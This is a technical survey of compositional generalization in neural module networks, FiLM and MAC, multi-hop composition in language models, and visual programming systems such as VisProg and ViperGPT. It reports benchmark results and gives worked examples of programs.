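### FiLM and MAC

FiLM and MAC, the single models that reached about 98% and 99% on CLEVR without programs, made these doubts pressing. The first, by Perez and colleagues (2017), in *FiLM*, sends every picture through the same layers. A GRU (gated recurrent unit network), a simpler relative of the LSTM, reads the question and produces a multiplier $\gamma_c$ and an offset $\beta_c$ for each feature map $h_c$, a grid of numbers that responds to some property of the image:

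$$h_c \mapsto \gamma_c h_c+\beta_c$$

A multiplier of zero switches a map off. One map in the trained network seemed to detect grey and brown. The multipliers changed that map's values for particular objects when the question was about colour.

*Compositional Attention Networks for Machine Reasoning* (Hudson and Manning, 2018) describes MAC, a network that repeats one general-purpose cell 12 times. Each repetition selects some words of the question, retrieves the matching information from the image and merges it with a running memory. With a tenth of CLEVR's training questions, MAC reached 85.5% accuracy, while the other models in the comparison, including FiLM and the 2017 module network, scored between 49.0% and 54.9%.

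Both models also did better than the module network on questions that people had written about CLEVR pictures. After further training on such questions, MAC scored 81.5% and FiLM 75.9%, against 66.6% for the module network. Perez and colleagues suggest that FiLM can adjust its features to a concept for which a module network has no module. That left new combinations as the main area where module networks might still do better.

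### Familiar colours on different shapes

CLEVR-CoGenT tests whether models can handle new combinations of colour and shape in images. In condition A, cubes are grey, blue, brown or yellow, and cylinders are red, green, purple or cyan. Condition B swaps the two palettes. Spheres can be any of the eight colours in both conditions. Researchers train models on A and test them on both.

On new combinations, the accuracy of the CLEVR paper's strongest model fell from 85% to 51% for questions about the colour of a cube or cylinder, but stayed about the same for spheres. Accuracy on questions about material fell less, from 90% to 81%. Later systems did better overall, though all of them lost accuracy.

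| Model, trained on condition A | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B |
|---|---|---|
| Single model with attention | 80.3% | 68.7% |
| Module network of Johnson and colleagues | 96.6% | 73.7% |
| FiLM | 98.3% | 75.6% |

Modules did not prevent this drop in accuracy. Johnson and colleagues explain that training without any red cubes does not push a model to learn that "red" refers to colour and not to shape. The module named `filter_color[red]` may therefore partly detect things that aren't cubes, and even a perfect layout will pass on its mistakes. However, the model in *Interpretable Visual Question Answering by Reasoning on Dependency Trees* (2018), which follows the question's grammatical tree, lost less, scoring 97.4% on A and 83.5% on B.

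Training on 30,000 condition B questions raised the module network's score on B to 92.7%, but its score on A fell to 76.1% as the new pairings partly overwrote the old ones. FiLM showed the same pattern, with 96.9% on B and 80.8% on A.

Perez and colleagues found a partial fix that needs no new training. To answer "How many cyan cubes are there?", they took FiLM's multipliers and offsets for cyan spheres, added those for brown cubes and subtracted those for brown spheres. The method applied to only a third of the condition B questions, but on those it raised accuracy from 71.5% to 80.7%. The image network had evidently learned colour and shape separately to some degree, but the part that processed the question did not make use of this.

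### New pairs of objects

*Systematic Generalization* (Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues, 2018) tests whether systems can answer new questions about familiar kinds of pictures. Its dataset, SQOOP, pairs pictures of five scattered letters and digits with yes/no questions, such as whether an A is to the left of a B. The 36 characters and four relations allow 5,040 questions. In the hardest version, each left-hand character has only one right-hand partner in training, so the system trains on 144 questions and must answer the other 4,896. Every version has a million training examples, so a shortage of pictures can't explain failure.

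Their module network has three modules, one for each object and one for the relation. For a question of the form X R Y, they compared two layouts:

`tree: R(X(image), Y(image))`

`chain: R(Y(X(image)))`

The tree was almost perfect on the hardest version, while MAC got 13.7% of the questions wrong on average and FiLM 34.7%. The chain did barely better than guessing, although it easily learned the task when training included every question. This is plausibly because the module for Y in a chain always receives the output of the module for X. If X had only one partner in training, nothing forces the two modules to work independently. In the tree, each object module receives the image directly.

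In 3 of 15 runs, MAC did better than its average, reaching about 0.5% error. In those runs, one of its repetitions concentrated on X and another on Y. A single model can therefore learn a solution that resembles the tree, but training doesn't reliably produce one.

Training didn't reliably find the tree for the module network either. Bahdanau and colleagues let the system choose between the chain and tree layouts, as N2NMN does. When it started with a 10% probability of using the tree, it kept to the chain and had an error rate of 32% or 48%, depending on the type of module. When it started at 90%, it kept the tree and had an error rate below 0.5%. A richer task would have far more layouts to choose from, so the right one would usually start with a probability below 10%.

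In a further test with the tree fixed, each module learned which words of the question to use. The modular network's error rate was 27.2% when the training data paired each object with one partner and 2.8% with two, compared with 13.7% and 9.2% for MAC. With slightly more varied data, the modular design therefore had the advantage even when part of it was learned. *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?* (2021) repeats the comparison and also finds that module networks do better, but cautions that they, unlike FiLM and MAC, received the best layout in advance.

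### Familiar phrases in new places

*CLOSURE* (Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues, 2019) uses CLEVR's pictures but puts one kind of phrase, such as "the same size as the ball", in new kinds of questions. CLEVR uses these phrases in simple questions, but never joins them to others with "and" or "or", and never uses them when a question compares two objects. CLOSURE's seven tests do both, changing only how the familiar parts are arranged. One such question is "How many things are cubes or are the same size as the ball?"

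The table gives average accuracy on three of the tests. Results varied between runs of the same system, by 20 points or more in several cases.

| System | In a comparison | With "or" | With "and" |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiLM | 66.2% | 34.4% | 41.4% |
| MAC | 65.3% | 75.2% | 63.7% |
| NS-VQA | 96.1% | 69.5% | 33.3% |
| Modules of Johnson and colleagues, generated programs | 89.2% | 34.1% | 37.6% |
| The same modules, correct programs | 90.7% | 44.8% | 64.9% |
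| Vector-NMN, generated programs | 95.3% | 64.9% | 32.5% |
| Vector-NMN, correct programs | 98.5% | 91.5% | 86.3% |

NS-VQA, which scored 99.8% on CLEVR, runs its programs with exact Python code, so its failures on "and" and "or" must come almost entirely from the network that writes the programs. That network is an ordinary translation model that doesn't generalize systematically, and exact execution can't correct the errors in the programs it writes.

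Even with the correct programs, the modules of Johnson and colleagues fell short of their usual accuracy on six of the seven tests. Bahdanau and colleagues suspected the interface between modules. Each module passes on a block of 25,088 numbers, which can carry details that only the usual next module can use. In their replacement, Vector-NMN, each module processes the image again and passes on only the highest value of each feature. With correct programs, Vector-NMN matched its usual accuracy on almost every test. The researchers left open why modules of the same general type as Johnson and colleagues' had scored perfectly on SQOOP when arranged in a tree, even with wide interfaces.

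They also measured how well each system recovers when given 36 examples of each new type. NS-VQA reached 100% on every test if the examples came with programs. Without programs, it reached at least 99.5% on six tests but only 51.2% on the one with "and", because the right programs were so improbable that REINFORCE never sampled them. MAC, which does not use programs, rose to 93.0% on that test but reached only about 80% on comparisons.

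Modules generalize to new combinations if the layout is right, the interfaces between them are narrow, and the training data lead each module to learn its own function. ViperGPT and similar systems get their layouts from a language model, so their success on new questions depends on how well that model combines what it has learned.

### Two steps inside one language model

A book's title leads to its author, and the author to a year of birth. Researchers call each such step a hop. Press and colleagues found in 2022 that GPT-3 models often knew both facts and still failed the combined question. They named this failure the compositionality gap. If the hops are $f$ and $g$, the gap is

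$$\frac{\text{cases with } f(x) \text{ and } g(f(x)) \text{ right separately, but the combined question wrong}}{\text{cases with both right separately}}$$

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested models on problems with many more steps: multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem in selecting numbers from a list. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time. The researchers then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became almost perfect on the kinds of problems it had trained on but failed on those with more parallel steps or longer chains of steps, even when its training examples showed the working. Some of its partial successes came from shortcuts, such as finding the last digit of a product from only the last digits of the two numbers. These models are now old, and because the failures came on larger problems, the results concern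 length at least as much as new combinations.

In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) measured the gap again on newer models, using prompts that contained ten solved examples and didn't ask for working. On four tasks, the gap shrank from 72% for the Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters to 39% for the one with 405 billion, with no improvement beyond 70 billion. Models that reason before they answer had smaller gaps. OpenAI's o4-mini had a gap of 18%, against 49% for GPT-4o, and DeepSeek-R1 had 31%, against 41% for DeepSeek-V3. The models in each pair also differ in other aspects of their training, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

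Khandelwal and Pavlick also looked for the intermediate answer inside a small Llama model by translating its middle layers into words. When the model turned a word into the Spanish for its opposite, the English opposite appeared in those layers. When it gave the birth year of a film's director, the director's name usually could not be detected there, even when the year was right. A correct answer to a two-hop question therefore doesn't prove that the model took both steps.

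### Why two known facts may not combine

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found a mechanical cause by training small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) on invented facts. Every fact appeared on its own in training, but only one group of facts also appeared in two-hop questions. The models learned to answer new two-hop questions when the second fact came from that group, regardless of which group the first came from. When the second fact had appeared only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance.

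The transformers had eight layers, which process the input in order. The model worked out the answer to the first hop by the fifth layer, so the layers above had to look up the second fact. But when the model trained on single facts, the lower layers could find the answer to a one-hop question, and the upper layers only had to pass it to the output. The second fact was therefore stored in the lower layers, which the computation had already passed by the time the fact was needed.

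Zhang and colleagues addressed this by making the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four, so the model runs the same layers twice. The second pass can then use any lookup learned for the first, and the models generalized to every kind of two-hop question in the test. A module network does much the same by design when it calls `find` twice.

Scale has not removed the problem in models that have only been pretrained. Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models with between 1.3 and 8 billion parameters on one or two trillion tokens (pieces of text) each. The test gave three people's birth years, stated that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three, and asked a question that required combining both kinds of statement. No model reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing, not even those with good scores on standard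 benchmarks. The 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50%, but most of that advantage vanished when 500 tokens of unrelated text were inserted. Allen-Zhu tested the models before any training in reasoning, and recommends adding simple two-hop examples early in pretraining rather than later.

### What theory says about written steps

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou proved a limit on composition in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024). The prompt lists two functions, each defined on $n$ items, and asks for $g(f(x))$. A single transformer layer reads it with $H$ attention heads, each handling vectors of $d$ numbers stored with $p$ bits. The layer must make mistakes if

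$$n\log_2 n > H(d+1)p$$

The left side is roughly the number of bits needed to write down an arbitrary function on $n$ items, and the right side is how many bits can pass through the heads. With 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, the limit applies above about 5,300 items. It covers a single layer that answers at once, not a deep network. It also can't explain Allen-Zhu's result, which involved six people and models with at least 24 layers, and where the obstacle was what the models had learned in training.

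*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves that writing intermediate steps lets a fixed-depth transformer solve more problems, provided that the circuit classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are different. One such problem is finding the final order of five cups after a list of swaps. The transformer can't do this for lists of every length if it must answer immediately, but it can if it may write a number of steps proportional to the length of the input, for instance by recording the order after each swap. The proof assumes that numerical precision grows slowly with input length, and it uses a slightly modified version of the standard layer design. It shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

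When a model writes out its reasoning, a mistake in an early step can spoil every later one. Dziri and colleagues argue that errors accumulate exponentially. If each step is right 99% of the time, independently of the others, a chain of 100 steps is entirely right only 37% of the time. A model that checks and corrects its work can avoid this accumulation. Intermediate steps may also help when the model doesn't write them out. In *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026), models trained to take these steps internally came close to the accuracy of written reasoning on two-hop questions, and took less time.

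### Reusable steps learned from reasoning traces

Models may learn something like modules from writing out their reasoning. Kong and colleagues divide a reasoning trace into skills, such as applying a rule to a string of characters, and routing, which determines which result each skill is applied to. Skills correspond to modules and routing to layout, except that nobody defines them and they exist only in the model's weights.

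Worked examples alone may not teach a model to use a step in new contexts. If substitution always follows the same kind of step in the examples, a model can imitate them perfectly without learning that substitution is useful elsewhere. CoGenT posed the same problem with the colour red, which never appeared on a cube in training. Kong and colleagues prove that training on such examples can't determine how a step behaves in contexts that the examples leave out.

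Reinforcement learning can help, because the model tries variations and training favours the ones that succeed. Suppose the model takes a certain step in a fraction $p$ of its attempts, and succeeds with probability $r_1$ when it does and $r_0$ when it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the step's share among successful attempts exceeds its share among all attempts by

$$\frac{p(1-p)(r_1-r_0)}{p\,r_1+(1-p)\,r_0}$$

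With $p=0.1$, $r_1=0.6$ and $r_0=0.2$ this is 0.15, so the step occurs in 25% of the successes. The result holds only if the step improves the chance of success and the model already takes it sometimes. If $p$ is zero, there is nothing to reinforce. This happened to NS-VQA in CLOSURE, where it never sampled the right programs for questions with "and".

In controlled experiments on string transformations, Kong and colleagues found that models trained by reinforcement learning on combined tasks did as well on single skills as models trained directly on those skills, and could also solve new combinations. Models did best when they first trained on worked examples covering every skill, and reinforcement learning then focused on combinations missing from those examples. When the researchers left one skill out of the reinforcement stage, performance suffered. Adding exercises on that skill alone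 didn't fix this, and only combined tasks that used the skill did.

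## Programs that call pretrained vision models

Module networks had to learn their modules and their layouts from the same answers, and each kind of learning made the other harder. VisProg (2022) and ViperGPT (2023) avoid both kinds of learning by having a general language model write the layout as a program that calls pretrained vision models. Researchers call this approach visual programming.

### Ready-made parts

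In a module network, a module's name described what its designers hoped it would learn. ViperGPT's `find` instead calls a model already trained to detect objects. It accepts any short noun phrase, so a question about muffins doesn't require a separate muffin module. ViperGPT's modules exchange boxes, words and numbers, which people can read and which contain far less information than the 25,088 numbers that Johnson and colleagues' modules passed to each other. The program's steps don't have to be differentiable, so it can divide, sort a list or look up a fact between two calls to a neural network.

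The drawback is that the parts no longer adapt to one another. The language model writes its program without having tried the vision models. Khan, Kumar BG and colleagues (2024) point out in *Self-Training Large Language Models for Improved Visual Program Synthesis With Visual Reinforcement* that a detector may easily locate a "white mug" but struggle with a "microwaveable mug", and that a few examples in a prompt can't convey all such weaknesses. No gradient passes back through the program, so a wrong final answer doesn't correct any of the models either.

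### VisProg, line by line

VisProg's prompt for GPT-3 contains an instruction to think step by step, a series of questions with their programs, and then the new question. For GQA, a dataset of program-generated questions about photographs, Gupta and Kembhavi wrote programs for 31 questions by hand and put up to 24 of them in a prompt. The prompt doesn't document the modules separately, so GPT-3 has to infer what they do from the examples and from descriptive names such as `Select` and `Replace`.

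Most of the 20 modules fall into five groups:

| Job | Modules | What does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Find things | `Loc`, `FaceDet`, `Seg`, `Select`, `Classify` | pretrained detection, segmentation and image-text matching models |
| Answer a question or supply facts | `Vqa`, `List` | ViLT (a question-answering model) and GPT-3 |
| Cut out part of the image | `Crop`, `CropLeft`, `CropRight`, `CropAbove`, `CropBelow` | ordinary code |
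| Calculate | `Count`, `Eval` | ordinary code |
| Change the image | `Replace`, `ColorPop`, `BgBlur`, `Emoji`, `Tag` | Stable Diffusion (an image generator) for `Replace`, mostly ordinary code for the rest |

Take an invented photograph, 800 pixels wide, with a laptop centred at pixel 500 and cups centred at pixels 120, 310 and 720. For the question "Are there at least two cups to the left of the laptop?", a program in VisProg's style would be:

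```
BOX0=Loc(image=IMAGE, object='laptop')
IMAGE0=CropLeft(image=IMAGE, bbox=BOX0)
BOX1=Loc(image=IMAGE0, object='cup')
ANSWER0=Count(bbox=BOX1)
ANSWER1=Eval("'yes' if {ANSWER0} >= 2 else 'no'")
RESULT=ANSWER1
```

The interpreter keeps a dictionary of variables, which at first contains only `IMAGE`. For each line, it looks up the inputs, runs the module and stores the output under the new name.

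| Variable | Value after its line has run |
|---|---|
| `BOX0` | a box around the laptop |
| `IMAGE0` | the part of the photograph to the left of the laptop |
| `BOX1` | two boxes, one around each cup in that part |
| `ANSWER0` | 2 |
| `ANSWER1` | yes |

Each module also produces a web page snippet showing its inputs and outputs. The interpreter joins the snippets into one page, which Gupta and Kembhavi call a visual rationale. If the answer above were wrong, a reader could see from the page whether the detector had missed a cup or the program had cropped the wrong side.

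They used these pages to trace errors in about 100 samples per task. On GQA, wrong programs were the leading cause of errors, affecting 16% of samples. On NLVRv2, where the system must judge whether a statement about two photographs is true, they estimated that a better question-answering model could raise accuracy by up to 24%.

The pages also helped people reword failed instructions, for example by writing "kitchen appliance" instead of "item". Rewording raised the score for naming objects in pictures from 63.7 to 75.7 F1, and accuracy in image editing from 59.8% to 66.4%. They had already examined the errors on the same images, so the higher scores measure how well a user can steer the system rather than its unaided performance.

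### ViperGPT and full Python

Surís and colleagues describe ViperGPT with the notation that Johnson and colleagues used for their 2017 system. For a query $q$ and a visual input $x$,

$$z=\pi(q), \qquad r=\phi(x,z)$$

where $z$ is the program and $r$ the result. In 2017, $\pi$ and $\phi$ were networks trained for the task. In ViperGPT, $\pi$ is Codex, a version of GPT-3 trained on code, and $\phi$ is the Python interpreter together with the pretrained models.

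Codex receives an API specification that lists the available functions. Each entry gives a function's name, its input and output types, a description in English and usage examples. One entry begins `verify_property(object_name: str, property: str) -> bool`; this function takes two pieces of text and returns true or false. The specification omits the functions' full code, which saves space in the prompt and lets developers swap detectors without changing what Codex reads.

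Most functions belong to a class called `ImagePatch`, which represents a picture or a piece of one. `find` returns a list of such pieces, `compute_depth` estimates how far away something is, and `simple_query` sends a question to BLIP-2, a VLM. A separate function, `llm_query`, sends a text question to GPT-3. In this style, a program for the question about the cups could be:

```
def execute_command(image) -> str:
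    image_patch = ImagePatch(image)
    laptops = image_patch.find("laptop")
    if len(laptops) == 0:
        return image_patch.simple_query(
            "Are there at least two cups to the left of the laptop?")
    laptop = laptops[0]
    on_left = []
    for cup in image_patch.find("cup"):
        if cup.horizontal_center < laptop.horizontal_center:
            on_left.append(cup)
    return bool_to_yesno(len(on_left) >= 2)
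```

| Variable | Value on the invented photograph |
|---|---|
| `laptops` | a list of one piece, centred at 500 |
| `laptop` | that piece |
| `cup` | in turn, the pieces centred at 120, 310 and 720 |
| `on_left` | the pieces centred at 120 and 310 |
| result | yes |

If the detector finds no laptop, the program passes the whole question to BLIP-2. Surís and colleagues' usage examples for GQA contain the same fallback, so for some questions ViperGPT is in effect just BLIP-2.

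Loops matter most for video. For "What did the boy do after he dropped the sparkles on the floor?", the program uses BLIP-2 to check each frame for the boy dropping the sparkles. It then picks a frame after the drop and describes it, and GPT-3 selects the best of the possible answers. VisProg can't run such a loop because each line of its programs runs exactly once.

Codex also adapts its programs to background information. In a task to return the car in the correct lane, it reversed the comparison it used for the US when a comment said that the picture came from the UK.

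### The results in 2022 and 2023

The table compares both systems with models that had no training on the task and with models that did.

| System and test | Score | Untrained on the task | Trained on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisProg, GQA (a subset) | 50.5% | 47.8% (ViLT) | – |
| VisProg, NLVRv2 | 62.4% | – | 76.3% (ViLT) |
| ViperGPT, RefCOCO (find the object that a phrase describes) | 72.0% | 58.6% (ReCLIP) | 94.0% (OFA) |
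| ViperGPT, GQA | 48.1% | 44.7% (BLIP-2) | 72.1% (CRF) |
| ViperGPT, OK-VQA (questions that need outside knowledge) | 51.9% | 50.6% (Flamingo) | 58.8% (PromptCap) |
| ViperGPT, NExT-QA (questions about video) | 60.0% | – | 63.1% (HiTeA) |

VisProg's 50.5% on GQA came from a majority vote over five runs with different example programs. A single run scored 48.2% with randomly chosen examples, barely above ViLT alone, and 50.0% with 20 carefully selected examples. VisProg and ViperGPT usually scored well below models trained for the task. But on the harder part of NExT-QA, ViperGPT scored 56.4% on questions about causes, compared with 47.8% for the best trained model.

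ViperGPT beat BLIP-2, one of its own modules, on GQA and OK-VQA. Splitting the question could explain this, but so could ViperGPT's other modules. Surís and colleagues chose a different set of modules for each benchmark. For OK-VQA, they supplied little besides `simple_query` and `llm_query`, so the programs could not call the object detector.

### How much of the gain came from BLIP-2

Khandelwal, Pavlick and Sun (2023), in *Analyzing Modular Approaches for Visual Question Decomposition*, separated these explanations by giving ViperGPT its full set of image functions on every benchmark, while keeping Codex and the same vision models. They ran BLIP-2 themselves as the baseline, and the published ViperGPT scores were higher by 6.2 points on GQA and 11.1 on OK-VQA. With the full set, ViperGPT's lead on GQA shrank to 2.1 points, and on OK-VQA it fell 3.6 points behind. Averaged over the two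 benchmarks, it went from 8.7 points ahead to 0.8 behind.

They concluded that the original advantage came from choosing modules for each task. The evidence is slightly indirect because they didn't have the original task-specific prompts and compared their own runs with published scores instead. Other differences between the two set-ups may account for part of the drop.

They also ran ViperGPT without BLIP-2, and then with BLIP-2 as its only module. A language model judged whether each free-form answer in the table meant the same as the reference. The last column gives the result from the better of two prompts.

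| Test | BLIP-2 alone | ViperGPT, all modules | Without BLIP-2 | Only BLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2, free answers | 64.8 | 63.9 | 55.0 | 64.4 |
| GQA, free answers | 51.1 | 52.6 | 46.9 | 47.8 |
| OK-VQA, free answers | 59.5 | 57.1 | 49.6 | 53.8 |
| A-OKVQA, free answers | 63.5 | 61.7 | 44.9 | 57.8 |
| A-OKVQA, multiple choice | 26.2 | 52.9 | 43.1 | 58.9 |
| ScienceQA, multiple choice | 37.0 | 36.0 | 33.2 | 47.7 |

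On the free-answer tests, ViperGPT kept 95% of its performance with BLIP-2 as its only module, which is less surprising given that many of its programs for these tests simply pass the question to BLIP-2. Without BLIP-2 it kept 84%, which Khandelwal and colleagues take as a sign that the other modules can fill in. The 84% figure depends heavily on the scoring method. Under OK-VQA's usual metric, which compares wording, the score without BLIP-2 fell from 37.2 to 7.7.

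Modules may also explain little of ViperGPT's one large win, on multiple-choice A-OKVQA. BLIP-2 chose the option to which it assigned the highest probability, whereas ViperGPT gave an answer in words and a language model matched it to the nearest option. ViperGPT scored even higher on this benchmark when BLIP-2 was its only module.

Question types that ViperGPT was not designed for also caused more crashes. Its programs crashed on 1–2% of questions in VQAv2, GQA and OK-VQA, but on 12% of multiple-choice A-OKVQA questions and 18% of ScienceQA questions. Adding example programs raised scores on the first three tests by about 2 points and lowered them on the other two.

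To test whether splitting a question into parts requires code, Khandelwal and colleagues used a language model to write follow-up questions in ordinary English, one at a time, for BLIP-2 to answer. On questions with free-form answers, this method reached 92% of the comparable ViperGPT version's performance. On multiple-choice questions, it scored 4 points higher than that version on A-OKVQA and 17 points higher on ScienceQA.

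### Programs that request more code

A system can also combine sub-questions in English with code. *Recursive Visual Programming* (Ge, Subramanian and colleagues, 2023) added a function called `recursive_query` to ViperGPT's API. When a running program calls it, the language model writes a new program for the sub-question, the interpreter runs that program, and the result goes back to the first program. The new program can also call `recursive_query`, down to a depth of ten. A later section covers whether such code counts as a generated module.

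The sub-question has to specify the type of its answer, as in "Return a bool, is there a black cat in the picture?" Otherwise one program may return the text "no" to another that requires true or false. Python treats any non-empty text as true, so the "no" would count as a yes. In tests, recursion without specified types performed worse than no recursion.

The gains were small. Accuracy rose from 44.6% to 45.6% on GQA and from 51.7% to 52.7% on COVR, a test with several images per question. The largest gain was from 61.6% to 66.1%, on one part of a test of spatial relations.

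### Training the program writer

Examples in a prompt don't change the language model, so it never learns from programs that fail. Khan and colleagues trained it on the results of running its own programs. As with N2NMN, there was no gradient to follow, so they used a simple form of REINFORCE. The reward $R$ is 1 if running the program gives the known answer, and 0 if it doesn't. For a question $q$ and a program $p$, training lowers

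$$J(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\log \pi_\theta(p\mid q)\big]$$

Programs with a reward of zero contribute nothing to the average. In practice, the model writes programs for many questions, the interpreter runs them, and the model trains on those that gave the right answer. The improved model then writes the next batch.

Khan and colleagues trained CodeLlama, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on about 10,000 GQA questions with answers but no programs. Its accuracy rose from 50.0% to 59.2%, compared with 53.9% for the much larger GPT-3.5-turbo. The trained model wrote better programs for other datasets too, gaining 14.4 points on VQAv2 and 21.1 on OK-VQA. It also learned how to use its modules. Early programs sent the detector phrases that were too complicated, such as "meat in a box", but later programs did not.

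Repeating the process eventually made the programs worse, because a flawed program sometimes gives the right answer by luck and training then reinforces the flaw. The researchers fixed this with little human work. For each type of question on which accuracy was falling, they corrected one program by hand and added it to the prompt. Training then remained stable for ten rounds.

A more expensive remedy is to reward the steps as well as the answer. Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026) do this in *Visual Set Program Synthesizer*, for questions such as "Which soda has the least sugar?" Their programs consist of operations on sets of objects, such as `FILTER`, `COUNT` and `MIN`. Every training question comes with a correct program, and the reward compares the set of objects $A$ from each step with the set $B$ from the best-matching step of that program:

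$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Suppose the correct filter selects cola and lemonade, and the model's filter also selects a juice. The step gets a reward of 2/3. A reward based only on the final answer would be zero if the juice had the least sugar and full if the cola did, although the mistake is the same in both cases.

On their own benchmark, a model with 7 billion parameters reached 93.8% accuracy with the step-by-step reward and 86.1% with the answer-only reward. On five program structures kept out of training, the scores were 88.9% and 74.5%. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a single model about ten times as large, scored 38.6% on the benchmark, or 42.1% when its prompt included the same product facts that the executor could look up. But Qwen was not trained on this benchmark, and the comparison included no single model from 2026. The method also requires tens of thousands of annotated programs,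 although visual programming was supposed to remove the need for such annotation.

In Cheng and colleagues' results, perfect object detection would raise accuracy by 1.3 points, and wrong programs account for the remaining 4.9. These figures are evidence against their claim that perception is now the bottleneck.

### Training the vision models through the program

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs*, leave the program writer alone and train the vision models. The only labels are final answers, and VisProg blocks the gradient by keeping just the most probable output of each model. Their method, EVPG, keeps all the probabilities. The detector proposes several boxes, the question-answering model gives probabilities for each, and the probability of a sub-answer $a$ is

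$$P(a)=\sum_k P(\text{box } k)\,P(a\mid \text{box } k)$$

Logical operations then combine the sub-answers. "A and B" has probability $P(A)P(B)$, and "A or B" has probability $1-(1-P(A))(1-P(B))$.

One of their GQA questions is "Is there either a laptop or a chair that is made of plastic?" Suppose, with invented numbers, that the detector finds two candidate boxes for the laptop, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the question-answering model rates them 0.3 and 0.6 for "plastic". The laptop is then plastic with probability 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.36. If the chair is plastic with probability 0.2, the answer is "yes" with probability 1 − 0.64 × 0.8 ≈ 0.49. Ordinary execution would return only "no". When the probabilities are kept, raising the first rating from 0.3 to 0.5 lifts the final probability to about 0.62, so training can use gradients to determine which way to adjust each model. Stack-NMN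 used the same kind of blending to learn its layout, but here the program is fixed and only the values are soft.

With BLIP as the question-answering model, accuracy rose from 51.0% to 54.7% on GQA and from 73.6% to 81.2% on NLVRv2. The gains were smaller when training did not start with programs that call one vision model and work up to longer ones. When the researchers corrupted a fifth of the programs, accuracy on GQA fell by only 0.1 points.

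By this time, most errors came from the vision models rather than the programs. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the programs, and Wan and colleagues found very few wrong ones when they inspected 100 examples from each dataset. Surís and colleagues had expected better modules to improve the whole system directly. Replacing BLIP with a newer VLM, InternVL1.5, raised VisProg's GQA score from 51.0% to 56.3%, but a still newer VLM and detector gave 56.2%. InternVL1.5 scored 63.2% when it answered the questions directly, so calling it from a program lowered accuracy on this test.

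Training a vision model through a program transferred better to a new dataset than training it directly on whole images and full questions. After training on GQA, InternVL1.5 gained 4.1 points on Open Images when programs called it in both training and testing, and 1.7 points when it was trained and tested directly. Wan and colleagues suggest this is because cropped images and short sub-questions differ less between datasets than whole images and full questions do. They tested only one pair of datasets.

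### Distilling programs into one model

If a single VLM is more accurate than a program that calls it, the program may be more useful as a teacher. In *Visual Program Distillation*, Hu, Stretcu and colleagues (2023) use ViperGPT-style programs only to produce training data. For each question a language model writes five programs, and the interpreter runs them all and records every call and its output. The method keeps one program that gave the right answer. A language model then rewrites that program's record as a short explanation in English. A VLM trains on both the answer and the explanation:

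$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{rationale}}$$

Writing five programs per question instead of one raised the share of GQA questions with at least one correct program by 45%. Training still uses the answers to questions that have no correct program.

The trained model calls no modules, so it needs only one model in memory, and it can answer with or without writing out the explanation. It was much more accurate than the programs it learned from, partly because its training data left out programs whose results didn't match the known answers. A fairer baseline is the same VLM, PaLI-X, trained on the same questions and answers without explanations. Adding explanations raised accuracy from 63.3% to 64.9% on GQA and from 75.4% to 76.6% on difficult counting questions, but left it almost unchanged (88.9% and 88.8%) on a test of whether models report objects that aren't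 there.

The difference was larger when people judged the output. Three annotators rated each answer to 600 questions. They judged 16.7% more answers correct than for the baseline, and found every step factually right in 87.2% of the explanations, a gain of 14.6 points.

Hu and colleagues also tried the method on Hateful Memes, where a model must decide whether a captioned picture is hateful. The programs reached 69.7% accuracy without training labels, compared with 61.4% for the distilled general-purpose VLM. Further training on 8,500 labelled memes raised the VLM's accuracy to 77.6% with answers alone and to 80.8% with answers and explanations.

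## Code as the reasoning step in language tasks

A text-only language model can't process images, so it needs other models to answer a question about a photograph. It can attempt a problem stated entirely in words without other models, but it can still split the problem into steps. Since 2022, researchers have compared writing those steps as prose, as sub-questions for separate prompts, and as code.

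### One word problem in three forms

In an invented problem, a bakery makes 18 trays of 24 rolls. It sells five-eighths of the rolls in the morning and 97 more in the afternoon, then packs the rest in bags of six. How many full bags does it have?

With chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out its reasoning and arithmetic before the answer:

> 18 × 24 = 432 rolls. Five-eighths of 432 is 270, so 432 − 270 = 162 remain. 162 − 97 = 65. 65 ÷ 6 is 10 with 5 left over, so there are 10 full bags.

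The model that chose these steps also has to do the arithmetic. If it writes 172 instead of 162, the later steps use the wrong number and give 12 bags.

Least-to-most prompting has the model list simpler sub-questions first and then answer them in order, with the earlier answers included in each new prompt.

| Sub-question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How many rolls does the bakery make? | 432 |
| How many remain after the morning? | 162 |
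| How many remain after the afternoon? | 65 |
| How many full bags of six do they fill? | 10 |

Decomposed prompting goes further and sends each sub-question to a separate prompt written for that kind of step, so the prompts act as modules. Errors can arise when one prompt passes too little information to the next. Suppose the second sub-question is "How many does it sell in the morning?" and the answer, 270, is correct. If the subtraction prompt receives only that number, the model may misinterpret it as the number of rolls that remain, which leads to a wrong final answer of 28.

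The model can also write a program and leave the arithmetic to Python:

```
rolls = 18 * 24
rolls = rolls - rolls * 5 // 8
rolls = rolls - 97
print(rolls // 6)
```

Python will do the subtraction correctly, but it will also run a program that misstates the problem. The `//` in the last line rounds down to a whole number. If the line used `/` instead, Python would divide correctly but print 10.83, which isn't a number of full bags.

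### Writing code and running it

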